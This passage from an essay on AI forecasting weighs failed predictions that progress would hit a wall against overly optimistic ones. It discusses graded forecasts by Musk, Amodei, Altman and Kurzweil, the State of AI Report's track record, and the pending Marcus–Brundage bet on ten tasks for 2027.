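The panel expects progress to continue through better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. If a cheap, small model set the records in 2028, the panel would be right, and anyone who had cited its findings as proof of a wall would be wrong. The panel would be mistaken if the best models that year led mainly because of much larger training runs.

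The panel predicted that its assessment would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and it soon was. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a ten-day period later that month in which AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, separate two algebraic complexity classes and produce a candidate theory of quantum gravity. A 16-year-old student solved several combinatorial conjectures with AI software on her laptop. VentureBeat adds that people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies. None of this contradicts the panel, which was concerned about the cost of scaling, not whether AI could do mathematics.

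### Forecasts that were too optimistic

People who expected rapid progress have also often been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent forecasts, most of them hopeful. Five had been settled by early September 2026, and only one of those was a success.

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes radiologists obsolete (Hinton) | 2021 | Missed |
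| AI writes 90 per cent of code (Amodei) | 2025 | Missed |
| AI is smarter than any single person (Musk) | End of 2025 | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce (Altman) | 2025 | Missed |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Correct |

Some of the misses are worse than others. Musk and Hinton were plainly wrong. Amodei was wrong about the software industry, but at his own company models were writing 90 per cent of the code by early 2026. Altman's forecast is so loosely worded that a different judge could reasonably count it as correct, since some companies were using agents in 2025.

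After Musk made his forecast in April 2024, Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. An investor raised the stake to $10 million, but Musk never replied. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) calls this the old forecast with a new date and offers another bet. Luu finds the same habit in the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in 2001 expected unlimited lifespans by 2011. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, but Luu checked the same predictions and found that 7 per cent were right.

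Less famous optimists have done better. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* describes the 2025 forecasts of Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two researchers who follow AI progress, as very accurate, with most errors coming from underestimating revenue. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, and actual spending was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion. These examples come from someone arguing that the optimists deserve more attention, so, like the Ledger's, they are not a random sample.

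A regular series of forecasts gives a fairer picture, because its publishers can't leave out the ones that failed. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) covers the forecasts made in an annual survey of the field, about ten a year. Of 59 from 2018 to 2024, 31 were right, 20 were wrong and 8 were partly right. The ten made in 2025 did worse, with two right, five partly right and three wrong. Most of the forecasts are about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, so getting half of them right is better than it sounds. The publishers say they could have scored much higher by always predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

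### Why failed wall predictions are easy to find

Most settled predictions of a wall have failed, partly because of how people word them. A forecast that AI will never do something fails as soon as a model does it, but it has no end date on which anyone could declare it right. All settled "never" forecasts are therefore failures, even if most of the open ones are true.

Some sceptical forecasts with a deadline have come true. Marcus correctly predicted that AI would not be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. People rarely list this as a success for sceptics, because he predicted that something would not happen.

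People who collect predictions add their own bias. The Reddit post that prompted Luu's audit appeared in a forum for people who want AI to advance faster. A confident critic's failed prediction is also more memorable than a cautious one that came true. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt tried to avoid this bias by collecting all 2,218 testable claims in Marcus's newsletter and having AI models grade them against the evidence available in March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong, though the result needs some caution because AI models did the grading and the collection includes far more than predictions of a wall. Still, it gives a very different impression of him than a list of his worst forecasts does.

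Even an unbiased run of failures would be limited evidence about the next forecast. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that language models have a ceiling, and that if they do, they will reach it in one of the 20 years from 2022 to 2041, each equally likely. These figures are invented. Five years without a ceiling leave 15 of the 20 possible years, so the probability becomes:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 0.375 / 0.875 ≈ 0.43

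The probability has fallen only from 50 to 43 per cent. The number of failed predictions isn't part of the calculation, because everyone who wrongly announced a wall in 2024, whether ten people or ten thousand, was wrong about the same year. Someone who had been sure that any ceiling would appear by 2026 would have to rule one out completely after the same five years.

The failed predictions count more heavily against particular explanations for a wall. Several critics argued that models could only repeat patterns from their training data, or that hallucinations made further progress impossible. Those theories predicted specific failures that didn't happen, so a new forecast based on them deserves little trust. A forecast based on the cost of data and chips deserves more, because nothing since 2022 has refuted it.

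### Precise forecasts and vague ones

Precise forecasts about what AI would never do have fared worst. Examples include LeCun's table and Taelin's A::B puzzle, which someone solved within a day. *2025 in AI predictions* records a more careful attempt that the researcher Jessica Taylor made in 2023. Taylor's prompt was to write a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and exactly two where a word appears three times in a row. Taylor wouldn't have been surprised if models solved this exact prompt by 2025, but thought they would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy.

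That wording allows for the usual objection that developers can patch any published example. Taylor still marked the forecast as false, and attributed the error to underestimating language models, especially reasoning models. Others might have graded it more generously, since "something nearby" could cover many puzzles and models still fail some easy ones.

Vague forecasts have held up better, mainly because little could refute them. Marcus predicted diminishing returns, a phrase he told Communications of the ACM he had coined for this debate. That prediction is compatible with almost any rate of progress, as long as progress costs more each year. Ruthenis's forecast that known methods won't produce general intelligence will stay open until people agree on what general intelligence is.

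In davegoldblatt's analysis, however, Marcus did best when he was specific and technical. The two findings are compatible because his accurate claims were mostly criticisms of AI systems, such as the claim that they hallucinate. Someone who tests a system carefully can describe its faults precisely and correctly, and the next model will often have the same faults, but it is much harder to know which of them will last.

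The best precise forecast still open is a bet from 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and writing a Pulitzer-quality book with little or no human help. A panel of judges will decide, and a task counts if AI could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of someone's work. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000. At those odds, Brundage's side is a fair bet only if AI has about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding. Early in 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put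 that chance at 17 per cent.

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that AI had solved approximately none of the ten tasks. That count already looks out of date. One task is to master the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and GPT-6 Astra has since done much the same in the ARC-AGI-3 games, though these are far simpler than commercial ones. Another is to turn published proofs into computer-checkable form, succeeding on 20 out of 20 papers. This is probably within reach, because models now write long computer-checked proofs of their own. A third is to make a Nobel-quality discovery, and judges might accept the solution of a Millennium problem as one.

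Brundage can win only if AI fails no more than two tasks, and the Pulitzer-quality books and Oscar-quality screenplays could easily be those two. AI would then have to manage everything else on the list, so Marcus may win even if progress continues at its present speed. His win would show that AI had not reached a very high standard by a certain date, which is less than most wall predictions claim. Losing would damage Marcus's case more than it would damage Brundage's, because Marcus agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.
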